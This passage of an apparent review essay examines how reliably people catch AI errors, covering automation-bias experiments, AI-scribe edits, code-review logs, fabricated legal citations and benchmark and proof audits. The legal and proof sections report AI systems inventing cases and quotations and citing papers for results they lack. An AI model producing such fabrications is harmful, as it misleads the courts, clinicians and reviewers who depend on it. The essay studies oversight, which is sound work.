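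The 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 estimates. That is far smaller than the drop in accuracy in the mammography study, but much of the difference comes from the studies' different denominators. The 560 estimates include all those for which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. In the mammography study, wrong suggestions lowered inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by 60 percentage points, but only 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Measured as in the pathology study, the effect would be roughly 60% of 30%, or 18% of all ratings. For the most experienced radiologists, it would be about 11%.

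If the pathologists' AI had been on the wrong side of 25% for, say, five of the 20 images, its wrong advice would have overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 140 cases, or 27%. A finding that automation bias affected 7% of decisions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of all the decisions involved wrong advice.

Other design differences probably matter too. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The pathologists could see which cells the AI had detected, which gave them something to check. They also gave a percentage instead of choosing a category, so a pathologist could move a long way towards a wrong AI estimate without crossing 25% and counting as misled. Rosbach and colleagues measured the AI's influence separately and found that its estimate had a weight of 0.44 in the final estimates, while the person's own earlier estimate had a weight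 of 0.55.

The count of 38 could also be too high. People often give a different tumour percentage when they estimate a second time, and some pathologists would have crossed the 25% line in the second round even without an AI. The study had no group that estimated twice without an AI, so it can't show how many.

Experience protected the pathologists somewhat from the AI's errors. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, the pathologists averaged about 0.5, and the most experienced group scored about 0.18 lower than the least experienced. But people who rely less on the AI also benefit less when it is right, and estimates were more accurate on average with the AI than without it.

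For half of the images, the pathologists had only ten seconds. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement 19 times with the timer and 19 times without, but the resulting mistakes were larger with the timer, with an average error of 28 percentage points instead of 19. A countdown imperfectly imitates a busy laboratory, where pathologists can spend longer on a difficult case and less on the next.

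### Whether the machine is the problem

People might defer to any confident answer, whether it comes from an AI or a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's answers to an exercise and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or from an algorithm.

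The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise in which the student had got four of the five parts right and deserved 8, while the others saw one with only one part right, which deserved 2. A list beside the exercise stated which parts were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark without knowing anything about the subject.

When the proposed mark was too low, teachers who thought an algorithm had given it ended up further from the fair mark than those who thought a colleague had. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22%, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. The plain averages differ by less, about 14%, with teachers ending up 1.59 points from the fair mark when they thought the proposed mark was an algorithm's and 1.39 points when they thought it was a colleague's. When the proposed mark was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

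Both groups' distance from the fair mark of 8 is more striking than the difference between them. If nobody gave more than 8, teachers on average raised a colleague's 5 to about 6.6 and an algorithm's 5 to about 6.4. Both groups left around half of the error uncorrected, and the label changed the result by only 0.2 points. Some teachers may have had reasons for giving less than 8, such as considering the one wrong part especially important. They also had little incentive to take care, since the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

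Doctors seem to respond similarly. In an experiment that Sánchez reports, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' diagnostic accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. If so, it would not help much to replace the AI with a human assistant who was wrong equally often, or to hide that an answer came from an AI.

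Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the algorithm's extra influence to teachers' belief in its ability and responsibility. But they also found that teachers on average rated the algorithm less favourably than the colleague, so this explanation is hard to accept without more evidence. Deference was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology, and schools would probably choose these same teachers to supervise an AI marking system.

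### Noticing an error without changing the score

Most of these experiments recorded only the professional's final answer. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) also asked experts whether they agreed with the AI. Its system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

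The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some errors were planted. The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, in which the AI gave the lowest possible score instead of the highest, or the reverse.

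The experts seldom revised their own scores, changing 21% where the researchers had planted an error and 17% where the AI was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. However, an expert who had already given the right score had no reason to change it after seeing a wrong one. Only 17% of the revisions made in response to planted errors moved away from the right score and towards the planted one, which is about 11 of the 312 cases with planted errors.

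Experts failed to flag more than half of the planted errors but adopted very few of them. An unflagged error may do no harm if the expert's own score is final, but it gets through if the AI's answer stands unless someone objects, as with an AI-drafted medical note. An organisation could reduce the harm from missed errors by making the reviewer's independent answer the default, though it would then save much less time.

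The 44% probably overstates how well these experts would do on harder errors. The researchers excluded eight of the 34 errors they had planted, because the experts disagreed about the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Such knowledge mattered for one error that the researchers had not planted. A biology video said that cells copy their DNA during prophase I, a stage of cell division, when they do so earlier. The AI system caught the error, but all 12 experts, whose expertise was in teaching rather than biology, accepted it in the first round. One remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge.

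Seeing the AI's scores seemed to make the experts slightly more accurate. On criteria without planted errors, their average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. But a researcher had consulted the AI's comments when setting the reference scores. Measured against scores based on the experts' first round instead, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, since no group scored the videos twice without the AI.

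### Advice from language models

A language model's advice may be harder to check than a label or a score, because it comes with reasons. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course therefore didn't fully protect them from the errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because all the physicians had taken it.

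Physicians may also fail to benefit when a language model is right. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked on complex written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians with access scored so far below GPT-4 alone. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

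Sánchez offers a hypothesis that fits both trials. A doctor can quickly check a suspicious spot that an AI marks on an image, but checking a diagnosis that a language model proposes in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. A doctor who could reliably tell whether the model was right would hardly need it, and one who can't may accept bad advice or reject good advice.

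Experts can also make both mistakes with images. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The experiment had 227 professional radiologists, many more than in the other medical experiments.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists treated the AI's opinion as if it were independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist and an AI are each right 80% of the time about a condition that half of the patients have. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. But both are looking at the same image, so a misleading shadow may fool them both. If they always made the same errors, the chance would still be 80% when they agreed.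 A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent can therefore give the AI too little weight when it disagrees and be too reassured when it agrees. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to a person or to the AI than to a person with AI help.

### When errors are rare

Wrong answers were common in all these experiments. Even in the best heart-sound block, the AI was wrong about one recording in ten. About a fifth of the scores in the teaching-video study contained valid planted errors. Every mark the teachers saw was wrong. A good AI product might make an error in one output out of a hundred, and reviewers could well behave differently when errors are that rare.

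Research on visual search suggests that reviewers would miss a larger share of AI errors if errors were rare. People who look for a target in a long series of images, such as a weapon in luggage X-rays, miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. One cause may be that people give up searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Another is that they need stronger evidence before they report a target.

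Signal detection theory shows how large the second cause could be. Suppose a reviewer finds each output suspicious to some degree and flags those above a certain threshold. Suspicion is normally distributed among correct outputs and among wrong ones, with the same standard deviation, but the average is two standard deviations higher for wrong outputs. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, the reviewer makes the fewest wrong verdicts with a threshold 1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) standard deviations above the average for correct outputs.

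| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones in every row. The catch rate falls from 84% to 10% only because errors become rarer. When errors are rare, most suspicious-looking outputs are correct, so flagging them causes more wrong verdicts than it prevents.

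This threshold makes sense only if a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad. If missing an error is *k* times as bad, the formula becomes 1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*) / (*pk*)). With 1% of outputs wrong and *k* equal to 99, the best threshold returns to 1.0 and the catch rate to 84%. Telling reviewers how harmful a missed error is could therefore help, if the organisation accepts the false alarms. It would help less with reviewers who have stopped looking carefully.

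None of these experiments tested whether the low-prevalence effect occurs in people who review AI output. That would require comparing rare errors with common ones while keeping everything else the same. The heart-sound experiment varied the AI's error rate, but always increased it as the experiment went on. The closest evidence is still the experiment with students who sorted blood cells.

Breast screening shows that professionals can work well with an AI even when they are looking for something rare. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group. But the trial measured how many cancers the programme found, not how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught.

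A screening programme can find more cancers even if its radiologists catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI misses ten cancers out of 100, and radiologists using it find 39% of those ten instead of the 71% they would find on their own, as in the eye-tracking study. The programme then misses about three cancers that it would have found without the AI. It still finds more cancers overall if the AI's prompts help radiologists find at least four more of the other 90.

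## Records and surveys of everyday review

Researchers running an experiment know which answers are wrong, but hospitals, software companies and courts usually don't. Their records show what reviewers changed, what they approved and which errors somebody found later. Errors that nobody noticed aren't recorded, so we can seldom calculate the share of errors that reviewers catch. For example, clinicians who corrected 300 errors in a month of AI-drafted notes would have caught 75% of the errors if the drafts contained 400, but only 25% if they contained 1,200.

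These records are still worth examining, because they cover people doing their own jobs with their usual workload, often for months or years.

### What clinicians change in AI drafts

Clinicians who use AI scribes change facts more often than style. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts of 200 notes with the versions that 73 clinicians finalised at a Californian medical centre. They counted 713 edits, many of which covered more than one topic. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. One draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump", which the clinician changed to 500 mg. Clinicians also made claims less certain, for instance by changing "due to" to "likely due to".

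This shows that clinicians did more than click a button on these notes. But Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study can't show how many drafts clinicians signed unchanged. The researchers had no recordings and didn't check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. Some edits added detail that a specialist would want, so an edit doesn't necessarily mean that the draft was wrong.

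Some hospitals also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such tools. When replying to real patients, clinicians used between about 12% and 36% of the drafts. In one hospital system, they used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. In another, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies.

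These clinicians clearly weren't approving whatever the AI wrote. But they may have ignored a draft because it was wrong, because they disliked its tone, or because writing their own was quicker, and usage figures don't distinguish between these reasons. It also matters that a clinician has to choose to use a drafted reply and can easily start from a blank page, whereas a scribe's draft becomes the medical record unless the clinician changes it.

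### Why omissions are harder to spot

When a note lists a drug that the patient doesn't take, the doctor may remember otherwise while reading it. Checking every sentence, however carefully, won't reveal a drug that the note leaves out. The doctor has to recall that part of the conversation unprompted to notice the omission.

Omissions are also common. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports made-up content in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences. About 44% of the made-up sentences and 17% of the omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

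The two rates have different denominators, and a conversation is usually much longer than the note about it. If a consultation has 200 sentences and the note has 40, the note would on average omit about seven relevant sentences, 1.2 of them serious, and include 0.6 made-up sentences, 0.3 of them serious. A made-up sentence is more likely to be serious than an omission, but serious omissions would still be about four times as common.

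Doctors leave things out of their own notes too. In one direct comparison cited by O'Kane and colleagues, AI-written notes omitted less than clinicians' notes but contained more fabricated material. Replacing the AI with a busy doctor might therefore lead to more omissions, although the doctor would at least have decided what to include.

### Where a reassuring figure comes from

O'Kane and colleagues also report that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from an older technology and mostly reflect the work of people other than doctors, so they aren't strong evidence that doctors catch the mistakes of AI scribes.

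The original study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), covers 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016. Speech-recognition software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers replayed the recordings to establish what the doctors had said.

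| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the software | 63.6% | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 | 461 |
| After the doctor signed | 7.8% | 21 | 328 |

Because the researchers had the recordings, we can estimate catch rates from this table. If nobody introduced new errors, the transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors, and the doctors removed 49% of those that remained. The errors left for the doctors were probably harder to find, since a professional had already missed them. Half of the doctors also took more than 23 hours to sign a note after receiving it, and their memory of the dictation may have faded by then.

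Typically, only the doctor checks an AI scribe's notes, because there is no transcriptionist. The older dictation software's errors were also often easy to see, such as "cereal" for "serial", whereas a language model's mistakes usually read well. But some of the older errors were just as hard to notice. One doctor prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours *as needed* for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

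Across all the notes, 4.7% of the software's deletions remained in the signed version, compared with 3.7% of its insertions. That fits the idea that omissions are harder to spot, but the gap is small, and most of the errors involved ordinary words with no medical meaning. When two researchers independently marked the same 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other had found.

### A software company that doubled its output

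Software companies keep much better records of review than hospitals do. A programmer who wants to change shared code usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it is merged into the product. The system logs each step.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

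Total pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Automated reviewers made up most of the difference.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
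| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. If the 11% also applied in early 2025, the number of such pull requests grew about ninefold. Catalini and colleagues' cost model would lead us to expect this when work gets cheaper to produce but not to check.

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read those changes carefully and found nothing wrong, but with more changes to read, they probably spent less time on each. The logs don't record reading time.

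### Why a flat revert rate proves little

The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly level, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The steady merge rate doesn't show that review was as good as before, because changes are merged when reviewers approve them. If reviewers become more lenient, they approve bad changes too.

Reverts are more informative because they happen after review, but their rate depends on three things. Let *p* be the share of changes that are defective, *c* the share of those that review catches, and *d* the share of the rest that somebody notices and reverts. The share of changes reverted is then *p*(1 − *c*)*d*.

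Suppose that 10% of changes are defective, review catches 60% of the defects, and developers later revert half of those it misses. They will revert 2% of all changes. Now suppose that AI writes better code, so only 5% of changes are defective, but review catches only 20% of the defects. Developers will still revert 2%. The result is the same if 10% of changes are still defective and review catches only 20% of the defects, but developers revert a quarter of the missed defects instead of half. In both cases, the catch rate has fallen by two thirds but the revert rate is unchanged.

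Developers often fix a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer were 2.6 times as common as before, while pull requests of all kinds were 1.8 times as common. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but a security hole or a hard-to-maintain design could take much longer to cause trouble.

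The company's records are reasonable evidence that the quality of its software did not drop suddenly, but not that human reviewers were still catching the same share of defects, especially since the automated reviewers may have caught some of them.

### Whether AI-written code gets less attention

Reviewers at this company gave AI-written code no less scrutiny than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The decline in review therefore seems to have come from the volume of work and the company's response to it.

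Evidence from public code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments than those from people, even though the agents' pull requests merged faster.

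More comments could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code had more defects. We would need a list of the code's actual defects to tell which, and none of these records includes one.

### Invented court cases

In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by November 2026, courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI. Most involved people representing themselves. The figure comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, and includes decisions involving false quotations from real cases as well as cases that don't exist.

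Every entry is an error that the person filing the document missed and someone else caught. The totals don't show how often the judge caught it and how often the opposing side did. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a case in which a judge in Louisiana found seven quotations that were misrepresented or missing from the rulings they supposedly came from. A law clerk had already caught other false quotations in the lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct them, then filed the new version without reading it or having anyone else review it.

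Fake citations are about as easy to check as any error in professional work. A lawyer only has to look up the case, and Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for doing so. But a fake citation doesn't look suspicious, because a model can easily imitate the fixed format of legal citations and no lawyer knows every past case. Charlotin's data also suggest that lawyers skip the check when they are short of time. People representing themselves may not know that they need to check at all.

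Checking that a real case supports a lawyer's argument takes more work than checking that the case exists. Someone has to read and understand the decision, and two lawyers might disagree about it. Courts are much less likely to sanction anyone for a weak argument than for citing a nonexistent case, so the database probably contains few of these subtler errors.

The database undercounts even obvious fabrications. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that courts probably miss many of them and don't mention all the ones they find, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. The database also leaves out fake citations that lawyers caught before filing. Nobody knows how many filings used AI, so 2,000 decisions could be a tiny share of them or a worrying one. The total was about 1,600 in the middle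 of 2026, but the rise could come from more people using AI, more judges looking for errors, or more readers reporting cases to Charlotin.

### Paid online research

Researchers who pay people to answer questions online also have to decide whether to accept each submission. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied these decisions on Prolific in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. Prolific also supplied participants for some of the experiments on lay reviewers. People who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories for an earlier, unrelated study, and some later agreed to share their Prolific records. For 408 of these workers, the team matched the histories with 712,930 submissions to identify those made with ChatGPT's help.

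Only 1% of submissions were made with AI help, and 5% of the workers made 64% of those submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases, the chat history showed that the study's instructions had banned AI, and the researchers paid for all 60.

Researchers may still have noticed some of the AI use. Approval on Prolific is a decision about payment, and a researcher might pay for a suspicious answer and then leave it out of the analysis. In most other cases, Sehgal and colleagues couldn't tell whether the study allowed AI. About half of the assisted submissions also included answers such as ratings or multiple-choice selections, which look the same whether a person or an AI chose them. Even so, the figures show that approval contains almost no information about whether a person did the work. This also matters for AI development, because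 developers pay online workers for human judgements.

### What people say about checking

Surveys can cover private checks that no system logs, such as looking up a chatbot's answer in a search engine. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. Only 25% mentioned comparing the output with another source. Others may have done so without mentioning it, but some described reading the answer to see whether anything seemed wrong, which is closer to approving it than verifying it.

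About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This saves time and should catch absurd answers, but it misses convincing errors, as Kelley and colleagues also warn. If models make fewer obvious mistakes, people who rely on this rule will check less often. Some respondents had already stopped checking because the answers had seemed reliable, though they could judge that only from the mistakes they had noticed.

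Not checking AI output is often sensible. Several respondents used AI only for entertainment, and one wrote, "I don't check the results because I'm using AI to be quick". The survey didn't collect evidence of what people had checked, so we don't know how many errors they found.

People may not report their use of AI accurately. Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and 11% of those they asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study. About 63% of the sample used ChatGPT weekly, and among the weekly users whose histories they examined, 68% had used it on a study. If those people were typical of weekly users, at least 43% of the surveyed workers had done so, about four times the share who reported it when asked directly. An indirect method that hid individual answers gave only 14%, so some people may have forgotten using AI or not counted minor help.

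That comparison concerns something people may be embarrassed to admit, but they may want credit for checking AI output, so the 75% is more likely to be too high than too low. The software records support this. Most pull requests still had a human review, but only about a fifth had one with a written comment. If a survey asked those reviewers whether they checked AI-written code, most could truthfully say they did.

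### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Reviewers may also become less able to find errors if they stop doing the work themselves. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this is already happening with AI agents, which carry out many steps without direct human involvement. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice but must still step in when the machine fails, which is when the job is hardest.

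Agents make AI work harder to review, according to Mitchell and colleagues, because they produce more plans, actions and text than a person can follow, and repeatedly ask for permission to continue. Users get tired of these requests and approve them without much thought. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. If developers train models on users' approvals, the models could learn from increasingly careless feedback.

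The best-known direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. The share of these patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 10).

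If AI caused the drop, these doctors would probably also find fewer of the polyps that the AI misses. But the study compared different patients at different times and had no control centre without AI. Colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Each period lasted only about three months, which seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and looked less carefully without it.

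Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about lost attention, which has a different remedy from lost skill. A programmer who approves a change after a glance may still be able to find the bug, and a lighter workload might fix the problem, but one who has never written such code without AI may not find the bug however long they look. An employer could tell these cases apart by giving the same reviewers similar material with planted errors every few months, with plenty of time to examine it. If they still missed more errors each time, they would probably be losing skill and not just paying less attention.

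## Audits of benchmarks, proofs and papers that experts had checked

Even reviewers who have kept their skills and have enough time miss errors. Some of the clearest evidence comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that researchers use to measure what AI models can do. In 2026, OpenAI and the research organisation Epoch AI audited three well-known benchmarks and found faults in a large share of the problems, including many that experts had already checked.

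These audits show how much experts can miss when the material is near the limit of their knowledge. They can't show that AI output has become harder to review, because people made most of the mistakes they found.

### From one error in 20 to two in five

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A computer compares the model's answer with the reference answer. Epoch AI had expert mathematicians check each problem for mistakes and ambiguities. It then arranged a second review of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

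In May 2026, however, an update on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid. It planned a thorough human review and released a new version in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, this version corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and dropped another 12, a total of 42%.

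If 42% of the problems were faulty all along and the second reviewers found errors in 5%, they caught only about 12% of the faulty ones. This estimate is rough because the random sample may have contained unusually few errors, and the 2026 review may have corrected small faults that the earlier reviewers didn't count. But even if only a third of the problems were faulty, the second reviewers would have caught about 15% of them.

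Reviewers could hardly spend days solving each problem from scratch, so many probably followed the author's solution, which makes it easy to accept the author's mistake. Some errors could be found without solving the problem, though. In the forum discussion *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader says the first public sample problem made no sense as stated, and the problem's author confirmed that it contained a nonsensical formula. Apparently nobody had reported it before.

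### Coding tests that reject correct programs

Programming benchmarks have similar faults, even though a computer marks the answers. SWE-bench uses real problems that programmers reported and fixed in public Python projects. The model receives the report and the faulty code, and its fix must pass tests that it can't see. Some of the original tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI asked engineers to review 1,699 of the problems. Three engineers independently checked each problem, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

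OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test, for example, required a function named "get_annotation" that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

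OpenAI looked only at problems that a good model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher, because choosing problems this way finds tests that are too strict but tends to miss tests that are too lenient, which models can pass even with a bad fix.

OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents investigated each flagged task by reading the code and running tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the AI's analysis. The agents and researcher judged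 200 tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers noticed lenient tests much more often, identifying them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

| Benchmark | How the audit chose problems | What AI did | Faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Reviewed the whole benchmark | Flagged likely errors | 42% of the benchmark |
| SWE-bench Verified | Took 138 problems that o3 often failed | Failed the problems, which put them in the sample | 59.4% of the sample |
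| SWE-bench Pro | Took 286 tasks flagged by a filter | Filtered the tasks, then investigated them | 27% to 34% of the benchmark |

The engineers saw only flagged SWE-bench Pro tasks, so the audit can't show how often they would have called a sound task broken or how many of the 445 unflagged tasks are faulty. An outsider quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of it unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, but the outsider doesn't seem to have counted tests that are too lenient. The outsider had reported the problems to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

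### What faulty benchmarks imply for reviewing AI

These experts missed many mistakes even though they knew the subject, had the reference solution, and were looking for mistakes in material that someone had already tried to get right. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that a specialist's approval makes a difficult AI output reliable. Adding reviewers may not help enough, since all the faulty SWE-bench Verified problems had passed a review by three people. Reviewers may do better on everyday AI outputs, most of which are much easier than a FrontierMath problem.

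The errors found in these audits also make human review harder to measure. When an AI output matches a wrong reference answer, the experiment will record a false alarm if the reviewer correctly rejects the output, and a correct verdict if the reviewer misses the error and approves it.

Better models help expose such mistakes. Suppose 10% of reference answers are wrong, the model's mistakes are unrelated to them, and the two answers match only when both are right. If the model is right 40% of the time, it disagrees with the reference answer on 64% of problems, and the reference answer is wrong in about one in six of those cases. If the model is right 95% of the time, it disagrees on only 14.5% of problems, and the reference answer is wrong in more than two thirds of those cases. Checking disagreements then becomes a good use of an expert's time, although it won't reveal mistakes that the model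 and the expert share.

Unexpected agreement with a benchmark can be informative too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly mention. The model's readable chain of thought helped people discover that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes, so its passing score didn't reflect coding ability alone.

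### Thirty mathematicians and 39 AI proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests review of AI work more directly. It gives AI systems research problems that people have solved but not yet published, and asks for complete proofs. In the first round, in February 2026, OpenAI posted ten attempts and believed its proof for problem 2 was likely correct. Less than a week later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that the company now considered the proof incorrect, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

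The second round was formally refereed. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 specialists judged 39 proofs from four AI systems, with at least two referees per proof, without knowing which system had written each one. The editors then rated 5 proofs essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. A mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction.

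The AI systems often set out routine steps in great detail and hurried through the hardest one. They might claim that a key result followed from "standard arguments" or cite a paper that didn't contain it. In one geometry proof, the system cited a paper for a theorem essentially the same as the one it was supposed to prove, but the paper didn't contain that theorem. In another proof, the cited result held *almost* everywhere, but the argument needed it to hold everywhere. The organisers thought a non-specialist would have had trouble isolating this error.

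The referees therefore caught some subtle mistakes, but we can't calculate their catch rate without an independent list of the errors. Their reports also compare the AI proofs with the human solutions, which would not exist for an open problem. Two of the submissions tried to prove the opposite of the right answer, and a referee who knows that answer can easily reject such a proof.

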